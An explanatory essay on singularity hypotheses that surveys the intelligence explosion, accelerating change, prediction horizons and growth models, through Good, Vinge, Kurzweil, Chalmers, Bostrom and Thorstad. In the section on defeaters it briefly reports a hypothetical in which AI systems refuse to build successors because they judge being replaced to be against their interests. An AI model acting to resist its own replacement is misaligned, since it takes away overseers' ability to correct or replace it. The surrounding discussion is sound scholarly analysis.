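# Singularity hypotheses: intelligence explosion, phase transitions and change of substrate

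## What does "singularity" mean?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a singularity is a radical break in human history that machine intelligence would cause. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) defines it about as broadly, as "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilisation, and includes robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology among the technologies that could help cause it. The term is broad enough to cover claims that have little to do with one another. Some writers mean that AI will speed up AI research, some that technology has been accelerating for thousands of years, and some only that nobody can predict what happens after a certain point. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings found in the literature and mentions critics who would rather drop the term.

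The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops having an ordinary value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of gravity give an infinite density. Around that centre is the event horizon, a boundary that prevents light inside it from reaching an outside observer. Futurists have used both the infinity and the horizon as analogies, and have not always said which one they meant.

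### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" enters this history in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) memorial essay for his friend, a mathematician and pioneer of computing who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people had known them. He gave the conversation one sentence in a long essay. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines or make clear which of the two men chose the word.

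The statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one to match a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical design, and science would develop explosively. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the version of the idea that people still quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under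 control". Later writers, including Chalmers (2010) in *The Singularity* and Sandberg, tend to end the quotation before that proviso. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. His expectation that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better.

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. Chalmers traces the term to an opinion article that Vinge published in 1983, but it spread through a paper he wrote for a NASA symposium ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993). In it, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.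 He named four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Any of them would bring a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because their most careful extrapolations now ran into an opaque wall. Vinge credited von Neumann with the word, but von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea.

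Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the word to its largest audience. He bases his argument on the claim, made in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), that biological and technological evolution both progress exponentially, because each stage produces more capable methods that the next stage builds on. In his account, more effective processes also attract more resources, so the rate of growth itself increases. When one method reaches its limits, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must, another replaces it. Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a "future period" of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly (quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*).

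According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account, Kurzweil has repeatedly said that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the machines. The same account derives the name "singularity" from a mathematical function that goes to infinity. Kurzweil (2006) had already rejected that reading in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, explaining that the metaphor refers to the event horizon, where densities are large but finite and seeing further is difficult but not impossible.

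### Five senses

Good's idea is the *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI's contribution to AI research makes AI capability grow ever faster. Chalmers takes this as the core meaning of "singularity" and does not require anything to become infinite. The process behind it is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then help to build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses that term even when humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement in his sense can happen without an intelligence explosion.

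Kurzweil's subject is *accelerating change*. He argues that technology speeds up its own development, so each century brings more change than the one before. His claim is about all of history, and most of the history he cites had no thinking machines.

Vinge's wall is a *prediction horizon*, and it concerns forecasters more than growth. Once minds better than ours steer events, our models of what comes next stop working. The standard illustration is chess: to know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. (You could still predict that it would probably win, which is a reason to be careful with the word "unpredictable".)

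A *finite-time singularity* occurs in a mathematical model when some quantity grows without bound as a finite date approaches. In a simple case from Chalmers, computing speed doubles for every two years that the chip designers work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the next six months, then three. These intervals add up to four years, so the model contains infinitely many doublings within that time. Chalmers notes that this is physically impossible. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a literal infinity. He treats the singular date as a sign that something outside the model must take over before then, though a model can describe a long stretch of growth very well before it fails.

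The remaining sense is a *change of substrate and scale*. The substrate is the physical medium in which intelligence runs. Today that is nerve cells, but most intelligence may later run on silicon chips. Sandberg lists a similar meaning, a shift to new forms of organisation. In such a shift, artificial intelligences might succeed humanity, or separate units might join into a larger whole, as single cells once joined into bodies. The shift could be quick or slow.

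### Three kinds of growth

Much of the argument depends on how a quantity grows. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor every year, so its percentage rate stays constant. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate keeps rising, with or without a finite-time singularity. All four columns below start at 1.

| Year | Linear (add 1) | Exponential (double) | Super-exponential, no singularity (×2, then ×4, ×8 ...) | Super-exponential, singularity at year 5 (5 ÷ years left) |
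|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 | no finite value |

Only the last column has a singularity, and for most of the period it is the smallest. It grows by 25%, 33%, 50% and then 100% over the first four years. It doesn't catch up with the linear column until year 4, and it overtakes the doubling column about nine weeks before the end. A curve heading for a singularity can therefore be flatter, until late, than one that never reaches a singularity.

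Kurzweil is the best-known proponent of the singularity, but he does not predict one in the mathematical sense. In Sandberg's reconstruction of his equations, each equal period multiplies the total by a larger factor than the last, so growth is faster than any exponential, but nothing becomes infinite at any date. Kurzweil tentatively ruled out faster growth because he thought infinite information was unlikely.

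### Where the senses part company

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who argued for the intelligence explosion, sorted the discussion into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon (the prediction horizon above) and the intelligence explosion. For each school, he distinguished a modest core claim from a stronger one. The core claims are broadly compatible: change speeds up, technology will at some point improve on human intelligence, and better minds will build better technology.

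The strong versions of the three schools contradict one another. Strong accelerating change holds that technology follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The strong event horizon holds that the world after that arrival is absolutely unpredictable. The strong intelligence explosion holds that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fission in a critical mass of uranium, so progress departs from its old curve. Extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099 therefore contradicts both the strong event horizon and the strong intelligence explosion.

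Sandberg's survey includes other models that fit one sense of "singularity" but not another. In his linear takeover model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Machines seem far less capable than people for a long time, then cross the rather narrow band of human abilities, which seems sudden to human observers, and keep improving. Superhuman intelligence thus arrives without feedback or acceleration. Conversely, several researchers fitted world population to a curve that has a finite-time singularity but involves no machine intelligence, though the fit broke down after 1970. A change of substrate could also happen without AI improving AI, if human engineers learned to copy brains in software. Sandberg expects very fast growth in that case too, but because skilled minds could be copied cheaply.

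An old FAQ of the Extropians, a futurist group, instead defined the singularity as the inflection point, when technology develops at its fastest and is about to slow down. By that definition, a singularity can lie in the past. Sandberg cites D. J. LePoire, who fitted the history of physics to an S-shaped curve and found its midpoint in 1925. Yudkowsky objects that the FAQ offers no argument about why anyone should care about that moment or what follows from it.

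### What evidence can settle

Four terms from AI research recur in attempts to measure these things. In training, developers run a system on large amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Compute is the amount of computation that developers use to train, run or experiment with AI systems. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given capability, and it rises as methods improve. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score systems to compare them.

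Accelerating change can be tested against long historical series such as population and economic output. Lists of turning points are weaker evidence, because recent events are better recorded and seem larger, and because the compiler can pick events that fit. Sandberg gives the example of Theodore Modis, who collected evolutionary milestones from many sources and found that an S-curve fitted them best, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil plotted the same data but concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade.

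As Sandberg points out, that record is weak evidence for or against an intelligence explosion, which would be a new process and not the continuation of an old one. The evidence has to come from inside AI research: how much of the work AI systems do, how much a given amount of research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, and whether progress speeds up when the number of researchers and the supply of compute stay fixed. Chalmers grants that the argument also assumes some scale for comparing the intelligence of different systems. Much recent modelling, Ord notes, avoids needing such a scale by tracking efficiency instead. Strictly, it describes an explosion of efficiency or of AI labour, which bears on intelligence only indirectly.

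Nobody could ever observe a finite-time singularity directly, but researchers can check whether a model that contains one fits the data better than an equally simple exponential. The table shows that data from the early years may do little to distinguish the two. The prediction horizon is even harder to test. Experts already forecast badly over long periods, so a failed forecast proves nothing about superhuman minds. A milder version predicts something observable, that forecasts of AI over a year or two should get worse as the systems improve. For a change of substrate, researchers can measure how much of the world's intellectual work runs on chips and check whether the systems doing it could keep going without people. How large a share would count as a transition is partly a question of definition.

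Dated predictions are the easiest to check, but a missed date is evidence against the forecaster's timing more than against the proposed mechanism. Good's date passed with no ultraintelligent machine, and so did 2021, which Yudkowsky had named in a 1996 article that he later marked obsolete. Vinge's window runs to the end of 2030. Unlike most forecasters, he also described what we would see if no singularity were coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off early in the 2000s because designers had failed to automate their increasingly complex work. We would end up with some very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up.

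## What is the argument for an intelligence explosion, and does it hold?

Good argued in a few sentences that ultraintelligent machines would design still better ones. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument as a series of premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails.

He uses three labels. AI, in his sense, is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

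1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is looser than many supporters would want. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100.

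Every premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because otherwise the conclusion would mean little more than that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it.

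### Reaching and passing the human level

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation will be an AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster.

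Some critics, such as Roger Penrose, deny that any computer could match a human mind. Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be a conventional computer. Penrose accepts that these processes are physical, so engineers could in principle build a device that exploits them. Others, such as John Searle, object that a perfect emulation might still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

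The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is doubtful too, because copying a brain more exactly doesn't make it more intelligent. Emulations could still help if they ran on fast hardware or worked in large groups. Machine learning looks extendible, because once it has produced a human-level system, researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Someone who rejects the premise would have to hold that humans happen to be at a peak of possible intelligence, or that we can create intelligence up to exactly our own level and no higher. Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

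In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the most detailed recent criticism, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He mainly disputes the claims about what would happen after that.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues from AI+ to AI++ by numbering the generations. The human designers are generation 0, the first machine that surpasses them is generation 1, and each generation designs the next. The argument depends on the claim that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create a system significantly more intelligent than any its creator could have made. This claim rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

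He names three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. His example of diminishing returns is a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then to a 2.5% gain. The table compares this with a steady 10% gain and with a slower decline in which the nth gain is 10% divided by n, starting with human designers at 100.

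| Generation | Steady gain (10% each time) | Halving gain (10%, 5%, 2.5% ...) | Slowly shrinking gain (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% ...) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 | 119.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 | 133.0 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | 155.6 |

With a steady gain, the machines pass a hundred times the human level at generation 49. With a halving gain, they never get beyond 121.4. In the last column, their level has no ceiling, but they would take about six billion generations to reach ten times the human level. In practice, both kinds of decline in the gain end the explosion.

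Chalmers notes, though, that the thesis needs to hold only for some class of systems that people can build, and only for the number of generations it takes to reach superintelligence. If a hundredfold increase in intelligence counts as superintelligence, 49 generations of 10% increases are enough.

The table also leaves out time. If every generation took two years, the steady column would be ordinary exponential growth and would take 98 years to reach the hundredfold mark. Rapid growth requires short generations, which Chalmers attributes to faster hardware, since machines running much faster than brains would complete each round of design sooner. He treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities, a distinction that Marcus Hutter later examined in more detail. Even if returns to intelligence diminish, Chalmers says, a modest gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together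 have some of the effects of an explosion.

In support of the thesis, Chalmers says he expects a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs, and so to a next gain well above 10%. As evidence, he suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but that it led to a computer rather than "nothing of importance".

Thorstad has two objections to this example. First, it comes from a single favorable moment, the birth of computing, when nobody had yet used up the easy ideas, so it is weak evidence about the thirtieth round of improvement. Second, it conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't fix the example, because Turing's machines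 had no obvious ability to design anything. It is also odd to call the gap between Turing and an average person small when the evidence for the gap is how much more he achieved.

These criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support, though they don't refute it. Chalmers claimed only "some plausibility" for it, and he counted diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

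### An explosion without general intelligence

Chalmers also has a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. It uses two abilities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. Programming might be an example. H is an ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and it rises when G rises far enough. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G will explode and H will rise too.

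Current versions of the argument focus more on automating AI research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) attributes to Chan and colleagues the view that this automation could set off an explosion in which years of advances happen within months. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, this loop can run through people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing equipment together, so it doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code. However, the fact that AI does a growing share of the research does not by itself show that each cycle adds to the capacity for the next.

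This version is weakest in its link between G and H. Programming ability could explode while the ability to make peace or cure a disease barely improved. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness, but he notes that it can be indirect. Happiness could increase even if better designers are not happier themselves, as long as they are better at creating happy systems and choose to do so.

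Chalmers considers defeaters the most likely obstacle. Natural feedback loops usually stop when they run short of energy or some other resource, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. He worries more about motivation. Most people may not want AI+, or governments may forbid it. The machines may also decline to build successors, because their designers made them that way or because they conclude that being replaced is against their interests. One AI+ that strongly valued creating systems more intelligent than itself could be enough to continue the process if it came first, but other AI+ systems might restrain it if it came later. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the American government would try to prevent an explosion, they agreed that it would not, because holding back would make a foreign power more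 likely to get there first.

### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, built time into the argument from the start in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Thorstad sets it out, a system's intelligence (I) changes at a rate equal to optimisation power (O) divided by recalcitrance (R):

dI/dt = O / R

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Once a system does its own design work, a more intelligent system supplies more effort. If O is proportional to I, everything turns on R:

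- If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.
- If R rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly.
- If R falls as 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and intelligence goes to infinity at a finite date.

Bostrom's most dramatic example uses the falling R. The system's intelligence doubles every 18 months while outsiders do all the work, until the system begins to contribute to its own design. According to Thorstad, the next doubling then takes only 7.5 months. By month 17.9 the system is a thousand times as intelligent as when it began to contribute, and the curve goes to infinity at month 18. These figures follow if outsiders keep up the same effort and the system at first adds an equal amount, which then grows in proportion to its intelligence. In symbols, dI/dt = kI(1 + I), where I is intelligence, starting at 1, and k is the growth rate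 that produced the original 18-month doubling.

Bostrom appeals to history to argue that recalcitrance would fall this way. He supposes that computer systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months, roughly the combined pace of Moore's law and better software, while the effort behind them stayed about constant. If so, R would fall as 1/I. Thorstad rejects both parts of the supposition. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The effort also grew, as sustaining Moore's law took roughly eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. If this record is any guide to AI, recalcitrance has been rising, and Bostrom's equation gives less than exponential growth.

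Bostrom gives further reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could speed up and copy the first emulated brain, and a system that knows little could read the whole Library of Congress or run on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these improvements are realistic but sees no reason why they should continue through many orders of magnitude, and he notes that Bostrom himself expects emulation to reach diminishing returns. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system's general reasoning might become good enough for it to take over its own improvement. Thorstad thinks these last two suggestions only restate the hope that an explosion will occur.

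None of this refutes the equation, which is useful because it shows that the two sides have to measure how fast design effort grows and how fast the difficulty grows with it.

### Returns on thinking about thinking

Yudkowsky addressed the same problem a year before Bostrom's book, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked what return a system gets from reinvesting cognition, which means using its thinking to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds that then do more thinking. As in his earlier comparison with fission, the process takes off only if each unit of reinvested work produces more than one further unit. He did not think anyone could settle this from first principles, so he proposed looking at several kinds of evidence, including chess programs, Moore's law and human evolution. He found human evolution encouraging for the argument, because hominids' abilities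 seem to have grown a great deal as their brains grew, with little sign that extra brain tissue was becoming less useful.

In the human case, much of what looks like a return on brain tissue may be a return on culture, because our ancestors acquired language and began to accumulate knowledge. The AI researcher François Chollet centred his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* on this idea. He argued that intelligence is always fitted to a particular body and environment, so a brain improved in isolation would gain little. He also said that people owe most of what they can do to tools, books and institutions outside their heads. No individual human has designed a mind greater than their own, and although civilisation as a whole might, it has been improving its own abilities for a long time and Chollet saw no explosion. He argued that scientists use the products of earlier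 science, yet need ever more effort to keep up the same pace. He had already argued about the speed of progress in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), and later added a note to it saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supplied the data.

Chollet is surely right that a lone genius without a culture would achieve little, but it is less clear that this prevents an explosion. Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn algebra, so the brain limits what a creature can take from its surroundings. AI systems also have a culture to draw on, because they train on what people have written. They can work in large groups that share results, which is how Chollet thinks human progress happens. Thorstad's remark about the Library of Congress is a better objection. Humanity already has that library, and its contents have taken us only to where we are now. To go further,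 researchers, whether human or AI, have to discover things that nobody has written down yet. Most of Thorstad's positive case concerns how quickly they can do so.

### Why the growth might slow

Thorstad begins by arguing that extraordinary claims, which he defines as those that are improbable before the evidence is considered, need strong evidence to be credible. He thinks claims of sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth are extraordinary. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. If intelligence grew at 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty. An explosion within months or a few years therefore requires even faster growth. That growth also has to last, and the acceleration of world population did not.

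In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply by dividing the hypothesis into a strong and a weak version. They defend both, but think the weak version has much better arguments behind it and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Defending the weak version carries a lighter burden of proof, but it does not establish the mouse-to-human leap that Chalmers had in mind.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. The number of new drugs per research dollar has fallen, as has the number of chip improvements per researcher. An AI would cope better than people with one cause of the decline, the amount of existing knowledge a researcher has to master. But the easiest ideas would already be taken for an AI too,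 and even a small decline in research productivity adds up over many cycles of self-improvement.

Progress does not necessarily slow as ideas get harder to find, because the number of researchers is growing as well. Suppose that each doubling of capability takes 50% more research work than the one before, but also doubles the work that AI systems do in a year. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If each doubling instead took three times as much work as the last, it would take 1.5 times as long, and progress would slow. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. Moore's law is consistent with either case. Chips kept doubling for decades because companies kept paying for more researchers, which Thorstad calls unsustainable, but in an intelligence explosion AI would supply the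 extra researchers.

Bottlenecks limit progress no matter how many researchers there are. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Making the nine-tenths a hundred times faster already makes the whole process 9.2 times faster. AI development also needs mines, chip factories and power stations, and people cannot make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

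Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel considered slow experiments as a possible bottleneck in 2012, in the collection that Eden and colleagues edited. They thought that a capable system could run many experiments in parallel and replace others with simulation or better theory. This works when the experiments are independent, but less well when each result determines the next experiment or when a simulation needs data that only the slow experiment can provide. A commenter on *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, a forum digest of Thorstad's paper, agrees that bottlenecks may exist and matter for forecasting but denies that they count against a fast take-off.

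The arithmetic suggests a position between them. A fixed bottleneck rules out research that speeds up without limit, but a tenfold limit would still allow ten years of research in one, which is about what Chan and colleagues mean by an explosion. Thorstad's claim that a single bottleneck is enough to halt an intelligence explosion is therefore too strong for the weak version. Whether a bottleneck would halt that version depends on how much of the work is hard to speed up and whether researchers can find a way around it.

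Physical limits raise a similar question about how far away they are. Thorstad again uses the example of microchips, whose transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and which overheat if engineers put too much energy through them. Chalmers accepts that physics sets some limit to intelligence but sees little reason to think that human brains are close to it, since it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached the maximum. Both can be right, because a limit far above the human level would leave room for an explosion, though shortages of energy and money could slow progress towards that limit.

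### Does more computing mean more intelligence?

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who in 2022 studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing rose exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If that pattern is general, exponential growth in intelligence would need super-exponential growth in computing. Thorstad also cites scaling laws, the formulas researchers fit to how a model's errors vary with its size, training data and compute. In the leading versions, the returns to these inputs are less than proportional.

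How much this weakens the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. Chess uses Elo ratings, a scale on which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a player whose rating rises linearly has exponentially growing odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already noted that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Linear growth on one measure therefore doesn't settle the matter, and neither does exponential growth on another. Thorstad replies that supporters are welcome to produce a plausible metric that shows consistent exponential gains, but in 2024 he knew of none. The relevant measure for the explosion argument is how much a gain speeds up the next round of research, and we can't learn that from progress in chess or weather forecasting.

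A related claim is that more computing will never make AI very powerful, since many problems become drastically harder as they grow. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that this is highly unlikely, because an AI can use additional resources and a small advantage in intelligence can have disproportionate results. Such results are easier to show in a competition, where a slightly better player wins the whole prize, than in research, where the difficulty comes from the problem rather than from an opponent.

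When Kirk-Giannini presented a draft of his paper with Davidson on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter challenged its default assumption that the number of automated AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). The commenter objected that a model does not give results twice as good when it thinks for twice as long, and that running two copies of it is not like hiring two people, who would bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies can work on separate tasks instead of trying to improve the same answer. He asked readers to imagine a machine that duplicates a talented researcher, Ava. A laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept weaker applicants, he argued, whereas every copy would be as good as Ava and could retrain and develop its own ideas.

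The commenter accepted this for the first few copies, but objected that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science has often advanced through fierce disagreement between people who think differently. Kirk-Giannini's argument is stronger for work that divides into many separate tasks, such as testing variants of a training method, while the commenter's is stronger for choosing which tasks are worth doing. Research needs both, so a thousand copies are probably worth much more than one researcher but less than a thousand varied researchers of the same ability.

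### How long does the third premise have to hold?

Almost the whole dispute concerns Chalmers's third premise, specifically the claim that each generation can improve on the last by as much as its own designers did. Thorstad denies that this will stay true through a long series of improvements, though not that it has sometimes been true. His objections become stronger as the series gets longer. Loosemore and Goertzel set their target at two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Three orders of magnitude is about ten doublings, and throughout them it would have to remain possible to find new ideas and overcome bottlenecks, with physical limits still far off.

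The objections are much weaker against a claim of more modest self-improvement. Thorstad himself says that declining research productivity may not seriously threaten a process that takes us only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. AI & Humanity Lab's *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It describes the most extreme takeoff scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change the abilities of AI models within a short time, and by enough to matter for safety.

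The two camps are closer on the facts than their papers' titles suggest, and they disagree most about the consequences. Thorstad argues that without a full explosion, it is much harder to show that AI threatens human survival. Rival developers would have time to catch up with any leader, people would have time to learn and respond, and anyone predicting a catastrophe would have to explain how machines without near-magical powers could cause it. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson think that a short burst of rapid progress would be nearly as dangerous. Thorstad's first point depends on how much calendar time the progress takes, because a burst that packs several years of research into a few months may end long before any physical limit and still leave very little time to respond.

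The general arguments can settle little about how probable an intelligence explosion is, as an earlier exchange shows. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh examined half a dozen arguments against runaway self-improvement and concluded that it may happen but probably won't. Yampolskiy (2017) went through each of the same arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* and reached similar conclusions, except that he thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

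## Which kinds of growth end in a singularity?

Bostrom's three cases are all versions of one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is a measure of AI capability or efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent p (Ord's r) sets how strongly a rise in A speeds up further progress. Bostrom's linear case has p = 0, his exponential case has p = 1, and the case that reaches infinity in a finite time has p = 2. In models of AI research, p depends largely on how quickly research gets harder as efficiency improves.

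### The growth exponent

The value of p determines how the doubling time of A changes. Each time A doubles, it grows 2^p times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice the increase, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is 1, they all take the same time, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last (about three-quarters if p is 1.4), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. In the table below, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

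| Growth exponent | Length of the first four doublings (years) | A after 9 years | A after 19 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 1.9 | 2.9 | never |
| p = 0.5 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6, 23.4 | 2.1 | 3.8 | never |
| p = 1 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | 2.5 | 6.7 | never |
| p = 1.5 | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9, 2.1 | 3.3 | 400 | year 20 |
| p = 2 | 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.6 | 10 | no value | year 10 |

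When A starts at 1 and p is above 1, the singularity comes after 1/(k(p − 1)) years. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec showed that lowering the exponent towards 1 delays the singularity but removes it only when the exponent reaches exactly 1. With p = 1.01, the singularity in our example is a thousand years away. After the first century, A would be about 38,000, compared with 22,000 for p = 1. An ordinary exponential with k = 0.105 instead of 0.1 would reach almost the same value, so a century of data might not be enough to tell the two kinds of growth apart.

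Some economists have treated a singularity as a reason to reject a model. Sandberg quotes a 2007 paper on the growth of knowledge that sets two conditions for a plausible equation: knowledge must not become infinite in finite time, and it must not have been zero at any finite date in the past. The first condition rules out p above 1 and the second rules out p below 1 (the p = 0.5 curve in the table, for example, was at zero 20 years before the start), which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a simple model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. He seems right, and the second condition is particularly odd because many things that grow had a beginning.

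### Computers that design computers

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the early researchers in AI, derived the feedback in these equations from AI systems that do computer science. He tracked the size of the research community, counting people and machines together, and the computing power a dollar buys. A constant budget buys more new artificial researchers each year as computing gets cheaper, and a larger community makes computing get cheaper faster. Computing power per dollar would double every four years with human researchers alone, and every two years when the machines match the human community in size.

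In this model the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any constant budget, however small. If a year's spending, at the starting prices, buys as much research capacity as the whole human field has, the date comes after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21 and a half, less than five times as long as with the full budget. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, but he expected research capacity to grow at least a hundredfold over the 11 years. He identified the continued fall in the price of computing as the assumption most likely to fail. Prices had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and as for those still undiscovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

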